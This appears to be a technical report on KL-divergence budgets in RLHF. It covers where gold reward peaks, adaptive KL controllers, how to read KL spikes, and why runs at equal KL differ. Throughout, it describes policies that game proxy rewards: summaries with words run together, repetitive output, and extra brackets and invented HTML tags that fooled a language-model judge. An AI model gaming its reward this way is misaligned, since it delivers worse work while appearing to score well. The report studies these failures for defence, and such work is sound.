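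Collecting new comparisons during a run should move the peak too. Gao and colleagues work out what would happen if a team retrained the reward model k times, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances d covered in each round add up. The formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

and the peak moves to k times the original d, or k² times the original KL. In effect, each round can spend the original budget again. With two rounds, the peak in the example would be at 218 nats from the first reference policy. They did not test this prediction.

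Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score. Two sizes are too few to show that policy size generally has little effect on where quality peaks. But the result supports measuring the budget in KL instead of training steps, because the larger policy had moved less from the reference after the same number of steps.

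KL in these penalty-free runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If quality peaked at step 1,000, KL at step 500 would be only a quarter of its value at the peak, and by step 1,100 it would be 21 per cent above that value. A straight-line forecast from the early steps would predict that KL reaches the level where quality peaks later than it actually does.

Adding a KL penalty or changing its size left the gold reward at any given KL about the same. The penalty made KL level off sooner, so its effect on gold reward was like stopping early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. If the gold reward result held generally, a team could enforce a KL budget with either early stopping or a penalty and expect the same quality, but Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

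### Steering KL to a target

Ziegler and colleagues, as described earlier, adjusted the penalty coefficient during training to bring each run to a chosen KL. From here on, β again means the penalty coefficient. At each update their controller computes

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

The KL penalty coefficient, β, rises when KL is above its target, pulling the policy back towards the reference, and falls when KL is below it, giving the policy more freedom. In an experiment with a small model and five random seeds, the researchers set the target at 8 nats. For summarisation, they instead kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

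The method is still in use. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* and OpenDILab's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* both implement it, with settings for the starting coefficient, the target and a "horizon" that controls how quickly the coefficient changes.

With the original settings, the controller changes β by at most 2 per cent per update, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The error is also capped, so KL at ten times the target produces the same correction as KL at 1.2 times the target. The controller can even out differences between seeds, but it cannot stop a sudden jump in KL.

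Adjusting β to reach a KL target can also cause KL to overshoot. KL starts at zero, far below the target, so β shrinks by 2 per cent per update. If KL takes 100 updates to come within a fifth of the target, β will have fallen to 13 per cent of its starting value. β then needs about as many updates to recover, and KL can keep rising in the meantime.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed an overshoot of this kind in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though they do not say whether a controller caused it. They compared ordinary RLHF, which gives one reward at the end of a response, with a method that spreads the reward over the response's tokens. All methods had the same KL target. When they plotted reward against KL, the curve for ordinary RLHF had a hook in it, because KL rose too far and then came back down as training converged. They point out that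 a rule for stopping at a certain KL might therefore end training too early.

Suppose the limit is 10 nats and KL rises to 12 before settling at 8. A hard stop at 10 would end a run that would have finished within the limit. A better rule is to save a checkpoint when KL crosses the limit, continue for a fixed number of steps, and stop only if KL stays high. The extra steps use some compute, but the checkpoint preserves the earlier model. This rule makes sense only if a penalty can bring KL back down, and the runs that produced the fitted curves had no penalty. The final policy also needs its own evaluation, because it may differ from the policy that passed 8 nats on the way up.

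A strengthening KL penalty can also lower the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive controller, starting at β = 0.05, in which reward began to drop partway through. The paper's explanation is that the policy had moved so far from the reference that the KL term came to dominate. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. An engineer could mistake the first run for overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward would instead keep rising.

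Some researchers apply a limit only after training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 in which the researchers discarded every run with a final KL above 20. In their experience, higher KL values went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. Checking KL only at the end avoids the overshoot problem, and they based the limit on the behaviour of their own models. The limit is still a rule of thumb, because an association in past runs does not show where quality peaks.

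### Later evidence on the peak

Later studies also found that gold reward peaks and then falls, but the peak is not a fixed property of RLHF. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained proxy reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model, then ran PPO. Gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with standard reward training, but kept rising for the rest of the experiment with their modified version.

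Their explanation is that standard training overfits rare comparisons. Suppose response A is truly better than B and C, and the data compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. With the reward values in their example, there is a 27 per cent chance that the single comparison favours C. If it does, a reward model that fits the data fully will score C infinitely far above A, and a policy with enough freedom will choose C. The modified method gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions, which keeps rarely compared responses close to their neutral starting scores. A KL budget set for the standard reward model would stop a run that uses the modified method while it was still improving.

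*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related objection that limiting KL only shrinks the region the policy can search. The policy still optimises the same flawed reward there, so correcting the reward addresses the problem more directly. That is right, but the corrected reward will still have errors, and a KL limit can still be useful against those.

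More recent results on policy size are less reassuring than the original comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies using language models as judges. In each step, the policy wrote two stories and the judge picked one. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, gold ratings peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. These peaks are measured in steps, so they don't directly contradict the finding that quality peaks at the same KL across policy sizes, but they show that a larger policy can start to decline much sooner.

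In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained summarisation models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The largest model trained stably with a KL penalty while using little KL, and they conclude that effective KL budgets vary with model scale. They ran each setting once. They also describe the usual recipe, in which the reward model starts from the supervised model as the policy does, so the reward model's size may have changed along with the policy's.

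A KL budget taken from a run with a strong pull towards the reference can also be far too tight. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of that pull by a factor of 50. With the strongest pull, the gold rating peaked at 357 Elo points (a scale based on pairwise wins) at a recorded KL of 0.061. With the weakest, it peaked at 1,122 points at a KL of 0.887. A team that set its limit at 0.061 would have missed most of the improvement. The recorded KL values had been smoothed, and the researchers say the plot does not establish a safe threshold.

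### A budget that depends on the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule for setting the budget from the number of comparisons, M. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that, for a KL budget K,

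gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit, K, applies because the policy must move away from the reference to find better responses. The second applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and give no information about the others. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget cannot raise the maximum possible gain, and the policy may exploit errors in the proxy.

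The budget should therefore increase with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in their experiments, adds about 6.2 nats.

The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak reward, compared with 57.1 per cent for M itself. Log M explained almost as much, at 99.0 per cent, so the data support the claim that peak reward grows slowly with M more clearly than they support the exact formula.

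These fits describe the height of the peak, while the budget rule concerns the KL at which it occurs. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so log M is not a suitable budget in nats for a PPO run. The rule is more useful for showing that doubling the preference data does not justify doubling the budget.

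Any rule of this kind also depends on how large the proxy's errors can be. Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme overestimates are much more common than under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that with such errors, capping KL or steering it to a target would probably leave true quality no better than the reference policy's. With KL fixed, the policy could raise its proxy reward most by making its rare exploits more extreme rather than by improving its ordinary responses. The open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so this is more a warning about future rewards than a description of current runs.

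### Calibrating a budget

To set a KL budget from evidence, a team needs at least one pilot run that continues past the peak in quality. The team can save checkpoints during the run, have people compare each checkpoint's responses with the reference policy's on held-out prompts, and plot the results against KL. A pilot that stops at a guessed limit may end before quality declines, and the team can't locate the peak without seeing that decline.

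The pilot will only narrow the peak to a range of KL values. If two checkpoints beat the reference in 70 and 68 per cent of 1,000 comparisons each, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. The team can't tell which checkpoint is better, but choosing the wrong one loses little quality because the curve is flat near the top. Repeating the pilot with several seeds would show whether the peak stays in the same range.

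What the budget protects also depends on how quality is measured. In one of the settings studied by Raychev and colleagues, 94 per cent of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating had the same opening line. That checkpoint would have fallen within a budget calibrated on the gold rating. If variety matters, the pilot has to measure it separately.

A KL budget from a pilot run applies to runs with the same reward model, preference data and optimisation method, including the form of the KL penalty. The reference policy, prompts, response lengths and KL estimator must also match, because they determine what a given number of nats means. When all of these match, exceeding the budget is good evidence that further training will make responses worse than the best checkpoint's. If the team changes the reward model or the method, the peak may move, and a reading above the old budget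 shows only that the policy is further from the reference than the pilot's best checkpoint was.

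## What a KL blow-up shows

A KL blow-up is a rise in measured KL far above the level of comparable runs. Huang and colleagues describe the clearest case in their reproduction of OpenAI's Reddit summarisation work. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds per size. Every run used PPO with a β of 0.05 and the same learning rate, and the paper covers both failed and successful runs.

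### Two failed summarisation runs

Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL values of about 50 and 85 nats. They scored well on the training objective, earning a higher reward than comparable runs even after the KL penalty. But when GPT-3.5 compared their summaries with human-written ones, it preferred the model's summary less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 80 per cent for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. The overoptimised summaries contained words run together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

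These KL values are very high for such short texts. A summary had at most 53 tokens, so the two runs averaged at least 0.94 and 1.6 nats per token, compared with about 0.4 for the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used. The missing spaces could explain some of this. Tokenisers usually assign different tokens to a word with and without a leading space, and the reference policy would rarely produce the version without a space in the middle of a sentence.

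The KL penalty was too small to offset the rise in the reward model's scores. At a β of 0.05, the penalty was 2.5 points of reward at 50 nats and 4.25 at 85 nats, so the scores must have risen by more than that since the start of training. The 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on validation data, so the two policies gained at least 1.5 and 2.6 standard deviations. If a reward model scores broken text that highly, optimizing the objective correctly leads to a high KL.

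The KL blow-up is therefore a symptom, likely of a weak reward model. On the same pairs of summaries, the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40 per cent of the time, worse than chance, while the larger ones agreed with it 73 and 77 per cent of the time. However, the small reward models matched human labels 63 per cent of the time, not far below the 67 and 69 per cent of the larger ones, so part of the gap may come from differences between GPT-3.5's judgments and human ones. A weak reward model also can't fully explain the blow-ups, because the 40 per cent is an average over several seeds and only two of the four small runs blew up.

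A later experiment suggests that the size of the policy was not the main problem. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a Pythia model of the same size on the same task, choosing β from values between 0.03 and 0.08. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 62 per cent of the time. They trained their reward model on about 278,000 comparisons labelled by a stronger gold reward model, three times the number of human-labelled comparisons that Huang and colleagues had. The two win rates are not directly comparable, because the gold model also judged the results and the training algorithm was different.

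### How the threshold changes the count

Any limit below 50 nats would catch both of the failed summarisation runs. A limit between 50 and 85 would catch one, and a higher limit would catch neither. The number of false alarms depends on the other ten runs. Huang and colleagues plot the KL for those runs, but their text singles out only the two high values. A limit of 10 nats, the top of the usual rule of thumb, would also stop any good run that passed 10.

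Even a KL limit that perfectly separated the two failed runs from the ten that did not fail would have little evidence behind it. At 95 per cent confidence, catching both failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22 per cent, and raising no false alarms in the other ten runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 26 per cent.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* gives the peak KL loss for all five of its training rounds: 0.310, 0.094, 0.105, 0.082 and 0.742. Rounds four and five failed, so we can count how many rounds any given KL threshold would misclassify.

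| Limit on KL loss | Rounds above the limit | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 1, 5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 1, 3, 5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.09 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.08 | All | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.09 adds three false alarms without catching the other failure, so a stricter limit is not always safer. This is a harsh test, because KL in each round was measured from the previous round's model.

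The number of failed runs also depends on how failure is defined. Neither of the two summarisation runs failed if judged by penalised reward, but both did if failure means a win rate below 20 per cent against human writers. A cut-off of 50 per cent would be too strict, because a small model can improve on its starting point and still lose to human writers more than half the time.

The most useful comparison in this case is between seeds. Runs of one model size with the same β and length limit should end at roughly similar KL values, so a run that ends several times higher than the others deserves attention whatever its absolute KL. The comparison is imperfect because Huang and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each seed.

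### Runs that travel far and improve

Reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards can often move far from the reference without harm. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a variant of GRPO, drops the KL term. It argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from where it started. According to Verma, DAPO reported better results than DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME competition problems in half the training steps.

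In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a GRPO run without a KL penalty raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on five benchmarks from 41.5 to 54.0 per cent, slightly higher than with the penalty. The paper takes the small gap as a sign that the model stayed close to the base model, but two models can have similar accuracy and very different KL values. Results like this show that a run can succeed without a KL penalty, but not how high its KL went.

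KL spiked unexpectedly during a long NVIDIA training run described in *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). The run used about 16,000 GPU-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight consecutive stages, with a β of only 0.0001. Validation scores stopped improving when KL spiked. At another point, scores on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell sharply. Each time, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, reset the optimiser and continued training. The final model improved on its starting point by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles.

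A team that stopped the run at the first KL spike would have missed some of those gains. It is unclear what solved the problem, because the optimiser reset may have mattered more than the new reference, and some stages also added training data, more responses per prompt or a penalty for responses that failed to end properly. The return of KL to a low value is not evidence of recovery, because a policy always has zero KL from a fresh copy of itself.

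Resetting the reference also makes the logged KL understate how far the policy has moved from the original. In the three-response example from the start of the report, with β at 0.5, the first round raises the probability of response C from 10 to 55 per cent, at a KL of 0.63 nats. If that policy becomes the reference, a second round raises C to 93 per cent, at a KL of only 0.36 nats from the new reference. The policy is now 1.90 nats from the original, almost twice the sum of the two logged values. Ackermann and colleagues show that, in general, k rounds at a given β have the same optimal policy as one round at β/k.

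In their summarisation experiments, resets still did better than a weaker penalty. The Pythia model's win rate rose from 62 to 78 per cent. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and a β of 0.3 had about the same proxy reward as a run with a fixed reference and a β of 0.06, but a much higher gold reward. The researchers think that long rounds between resets lead the policy to regions where small changes barely affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. Resets did not have this advantage on AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset. For their largest model, resets won 49 per cent of comparisons there, while a fixed penalty won 53 per cent.

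*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a more general argument for resets. The policy can improve much only if the penalty for moving away from the base model is weak, but a weak penalty doesn't stop the policy from losing good responses that the base model could produce. With regular resets, the policy can reach the optimum and keep those responses, as long as the optimization in each round is accurate enough.

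Verma prefers to keep the base model as the reference and raise β or stop earlier, because a moving reference no longer anchors the policy to the base model's abilities. But *ARMOR* (2026) got better results by moving the reference. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until just before the validation score declined, then continued training with that checkpoint as the reference. With the base model as the reference, performance quickly deteriorated. A team can get some of the benefit of each approach by resetting the reference used in the penalty while still logging KL from the original model.

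### When free movement goes wrong

Some runs with checkable answers do fail without a KL penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. The researchers suspect that their particular task is the cause. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the penalty on tokens the model was already fairly sure of. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 26.6 per cent without the penalty, 29.4 per cent at a weight of 0.001 and 26.2 per cent at 0.005. The run without the penalty became repetitive, and the strongest penalty slowed learning.

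The quality of the reward seems to matter more than whether a run has a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with rewards from either a rule that checked the answer or a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
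| 0.5 billion parameters, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With the rule, the larger model did equally well with or without a KL penalty. With the judge, it could no longer solve the problems once the penalty was removed. Models trained without the penalty had learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The experiment varied the penalty and did not test KL as a warning sign, and the results for the larger model seem to come from single runs. Still, it suggests that the harm from letting a policy move freely depends on the reward, which is a good reason to take a KL blow-up more seriously when a model supplies the reward.

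### Spike, climb and plateau

The shape of the KL curve narrows down the possible causes, although each shape has both harmless and harmful ones.

| Shape | Harmless causes | Harmful causes | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden spike | A rare token under k3; responses hitting the length limit | One oversized update; a mismatch between sampler and trainer | k1 on the same tokens, then a held-out score |
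| Steady climb | Ordinary learning | Exploitation of the reward | Held-out score over the same steps |
| High plateau | Reward and penalty in balance | A policy stuck on a few responses | Variety of the responses |

Something in the few steps around a KL spike usually causes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists a learning rate that is too high first among the causes of exploding KL, and recommends cutting the rate by a factor of two to five. It also lists a faulty value function, the part of PPO that predicts future reward.

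Reward can help distinguish a broken update from an exploited reward model. In the fifth round of *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, one oversized update caused the damage, and average reward fell to 0.19 from 0.66 in the previous round. In the two summarisation runs, both reward and KL were high. A KL spike with falling reward therefore suggests an optimisation fault, while rising reward is compatible with either real progress or exploitation.

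Some runs recover from unstable KL. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025) describes a run in which responses grew until they hit the 2,048-token limit. KL fluctuated, then settled as the model learned to give shorter answers, which tended to be more accurate. But a stable KL after a spike doesn't by itself show recovery, because the model in the fifth round stayed degenerate after its KL had fallen.

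For agents that use tools over many turns, a spike is more likely to come from differences between the sampler and the trainer. Lambert reports that TMax, a project to train agents that work in a computer terminal, had no instabilities below five turns and increasing instabilities beyond ten. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. Lambert thinks the main danger in such runs is drift from the policy that generated the data, which KL from the starting model doesn't measure.

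A steady climb in KL is the hardest pattern to judge, because it can cover both the useful and the harmful part of a run. *APO* (2025) compares training an image-reasoning model with and without a KL penalty. On MathVista, a visual mathematics test, the unpenalised model did better at most steps, but its score then began to fall while the penalised model kept improving. *APO* attributes the decline to the model forgetting earlier knowledge as it moved further from the reference. Stopping as soon as KL began to rise would have avoided the decline but also lost the early lead.

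Verma's failure catalogue gives rough timings for two harmful kinds of KL increase. When a policy learns to exploit the reward with repetitive nonsense, KL typically rises over steps 50 to 150. In reference drift, held-out scores fall over steps 100 to 300. These ranges come from small-budget runs and will shift with batch size and learning rate, so they are more useful for scheduling evaluations than for diagnosing a failure.

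KL often levels off at a high value only because moving further from the reference policy would no longer gain more reward than the penalty subtracts. *GRPO-λ* (2025) changes how GRPO assigns credit to individual tokens. KL was higher than with ordinary GRPO but stayed quite stable, and training accuracy was higher at every setting the researchers tried. They say KL didn't explode because they limited negative updates. Accuracy on held-out problems would be stronger evidence that the extra distance did no harm.

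But a collapsed policy can also have a flat KL curve. If a policy always gives the same response to a prompt, its KL on that prompt is minus the logarithm of the response's probability under the reference policy, and this stays constant as long as the response doesn't change.

Other measurements can reveal a collapse earlier. In multi-turn training, *RAGEN* (2025) found that the spread of rewards and the entropy of the outputs often became unstable before average reward fell, while spikes in the gradient norm marked collapses that did not reverse. Ackermann and colleagues also saw the gradient norm rise as their policy began to exploit the judge. Logging all of these alongside KL takes little extra compute.

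### When to stop and when to read samples

A KL blow-up is good evidence of failure when the reward comes from a learned reward model or a language-model judge, KL is several times higher than in sibling runs, and the rise remains when KL is measured on fresh samples with a reliable estimator. It is then reasonable to stop the run if the team keeps the checkpoints. If the rewards are verifiable and held-out scores are improving, the same KL value is only a reason to look at the responses.

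Crossing a KL limit is weaker evidence of failure when healthy runs often cross it too. Suppose one run in six fails, as in the summarisation experiments, and 90 per cent of failed runs cross the limit. If 10 per cent of healthy runs also cross it, a run that crosses has a 64 per cent chance of being a failure. If half of healthy runs cross it, as might happen in long reasoning runs without a penalty, the chance is only 26 per cent.

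Reading samples takes little time, so it is worth doing in either case. If a fault affects a fifth of responses, 20 random samples have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one faulty response, but the chance is only 18 per cent if the fault affects 1 per cent of responses. For rare faults, it is therefore better to start with the responses that have the highest KL and the highest reward. Run-together words are obvious on reading, but subtler faults, such as a confident wrong answer or a loss of variety across many responses, need a held-out test as well.

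## Why runs with equal KL can differ in quality, and how a run can fail at low KL

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a good answer, a bland answer and a reward exploit, which is a bad answer that the reward model scores highly. Two runs start from the same reference policy and end with different favourites:

| | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reference | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
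| Good answer | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bland answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exploit | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average proxy reward | | | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average gold reward | | | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| KL (nats) | | | 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

In each run, one response rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the bland answer falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and the third response stays where it was. KL is therefore 0.8 × log 8 − 0.1 × log 8, or 1.46 nats, in both runs. It measures how far the probability moved but not which response gained it. The proxy score is also the same in both runs, because the good answer and the exploit receive the same score. An engineer who logged only KL and the proxy score couldn't tell the runs apart, although Run A greatly improved the responses and Run B made them much worse.

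Reward models can fail to separate good responses from bad ones because they reduce many qualities to one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive the same score.

### How a KL penalty treats an exploit

Neither run ends at the optimum of the RLHF objective described earlier. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, uses the same optimum to compare any two responses a and b:

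π(a) / π(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

where r is the proxy reward. If the reference gives two responses the same probability, only the proxy reward separates them. In the example, the good answer and the exploit also have the same proxy reward, so they end up equally likely. With β at 0.28, the optimal policy gives each of them 0.45 and the bland answer 0.1. The proxy reward is 0.9, as in both runs, and KL is 1.15 nats. The gold reward is 0.5, the same as before training.

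A small scoring error can make the policy favor an exploit over a good answer. If the exploit scores 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, the ratio of exploits to good answers under the optimal policy is about 7.4 times the reference's. The two would be equally likely only if the reference wrote the exploit about 1/7.4 as often as the good answer.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests what happens when a checker accepts both correct answers and exploits. A strong KL penalty keeps the exploits' share of accepted answers at the base model's level. In settings where training without a strong penalty would have lowered that share, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 prevented the reduction, and mean accuracy over ten seeds fell from 0.978 to 0.821. In other settings, GRPO raised the exploits' share by 0.66, so a pull towards the base model would have helped. A lower KL therefore means better responses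 only when the base model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise produce.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

The same KL can also represent very different amounts of optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. They suggest this is because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while each reinforcement learning update starts from where the last one ended.

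The formula for best-of-n's KL helps explain why it is so economical. Rank all the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction that rank below a given response. Best-of-n keeps that response only if the other n − 1 draws all rank lower, so it multiplies the response's probability by n × u^(n−1). The log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among the responses that best-of-n keeps, log u averages −1/n, which gives

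KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-n changes a response's probability based only on its rank by proxy score, so none of its KL comes from changes that don't affect the score. If proxy scores are normally distributed, raising their average by m standard deviations requires a KL of at least m²/2 nats. Best-of-1,000 raises the average by 3.24 standard deviations, which requires at least 5.25 nats, and its KL is 5.91 nats. Reinforcement learning can also change a policy's wording, length or format in ways that don't affect the reward, and these changes add to its KL.

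A KL threshold shared by best-of-n and reinforcement learning is almost meaningless. Best-of-n reaches 10 nats only with extreme selection, at about n = 60,000, while reinforcement learning runs on short summaries often pass 10 nats without anything unusual happening.

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, although it gives clean trends within one method. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between the two rewards, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n. Choosing the method with the lower KL would have meant choosing best-of-n, despite its lower peak.

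Even among PPO runs, the way a run keeps KL low may affect its quality. PPO limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, which also slows the growth of KL from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues report that this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

### The best-of-n formula is an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n. Researchers have often used it as the exact value, but the true KL can be much lower when the reference policy often gives the same response to a prompt.

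Their simplest example has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has a probability of 1/2^n. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the better response, and its KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula keeps rising:

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
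| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The derivation above treats u as continuous, which assumes that no two draws are ever the same response. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the reference's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the formula for n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats too high. This condition is realistic for long, varied text but not for multiple-choice answers or one-line replies. If the reference produces the top-scoring response 5 per cent of the time, the KL of best-of-n cannot exceed 3.0 nats for that prompt, whatever n is.

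They also propose an estimator that uses the reference probability of the response that best-of-n selected. Its estimate never exceeds the formula's value, and it was close to the true KL in their tests. They conjecture, but have not proved, that its average is never below the true KL. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials.

The correction doesn't make KL a good way to compare methods. If best-of-n's true KL is lower than the formula gives, reinforcement learning looks even less KL-efficient by comparison. The correction does matter to a team that sets a KL limit from best-of-n experiments on short answers, because the KL values it plots may be several times too high.

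### Algorithms with different frontiers

Two reinforcement learning algorithms can also get different results at the same KL. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) changed only where the policy starts writing. The policy writes each summary from the beginning in ordinary PPO, but in their method, DR-PO, it continues from a random point in a human-written summary, so it gets more practice at finishing texts that began well.

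They trained 2.8-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts, with three seeds per method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation.

| Method | KL | Reward-model score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.3 | – | 52.6% |
| PPO | 16.3 | 1.17 | 62.3% |
| DR-PO | 16.8 | 1.52 | 70.2% |

PPO and DR-PO differ by 8 points in win rate but by only 0.5 in KL, less than the variation between seeds, so their KL values give no reason to prefer either. DPO had more than twice the KL of the others but was still far better than the reference, the supervised model that all three started from, which won 31.6 per cent of the time.

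Chang and colleagues also varied the share of summaries that started partway through. At 75 per cent, KL was 14.3 and the win rate was 64.3 per cent, compared with 15.1 and 60.7 per cent for PPO. Each setting had only one seed, so the differences between neighbouring settings may be noise. DR-PO also did better than PPO on news articles, which neither policy had trained on. Its summaries won 12.0 per cent of comparisons, while PPO's won 8.5 per cent.

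A plot of reward against KL is a better way to compare algorithms than a single pair of numbers, but its meaning depends on how it was made. Chang and colleagues grouped the test results of their final policies by KL, and DR-PO had the higher reward in most groups. Their plot shows how reward varies with KL across the outputs of a finished policy. A curve made from successive checkpoints instead shows how reward changes as training moves the policy further from the reference, and it may have a different shape.

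Chan and colleagues plotted the second kind of curve for their method, which spreads the reward over a response's tokens and gives more to tokens with higher attention weights in the reward model. The method achieved a higher reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every KL. They prove that spreading the reward this way doesn't change which policy is optimal, so the difference must come from how training searches for that policy. In a dialogue experiment where both methods had the same KL target, an automated judge preferred the new method's responses 69 per cent of the time.

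Plots of reward against KL usually show the proxy reward, as in the experiments by Amini and colleagues. A higher proxy reward at the same KL can come from better responses or from exploiting the proxy more efficiently. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, for example, a KL penalty raised only the proxy reward.

In the reference-reset experiments described earlier, by contrast, the gold reward improved at a similar proxy reward. Resets don't change the optimal policy if the penalties are matched, so Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the path of training must matter.

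### Cheap exploits

A run can also develop a serious fault while its KL stays low. Suppose the reference policy produces some exploit once in a million responses, and training raises this to 1 per cent while leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses alone. The KL is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.08 nats

The exploit has become 10,000 times more common, but KL includes only the logarithm of that increase, multiplied by the exploit's new share of 1 per cent. The table gives the KL, in nats, for exploits with different starting frequencies.

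| Frequency under the reference | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.76 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.21 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 | 2.44 | 13.1 |

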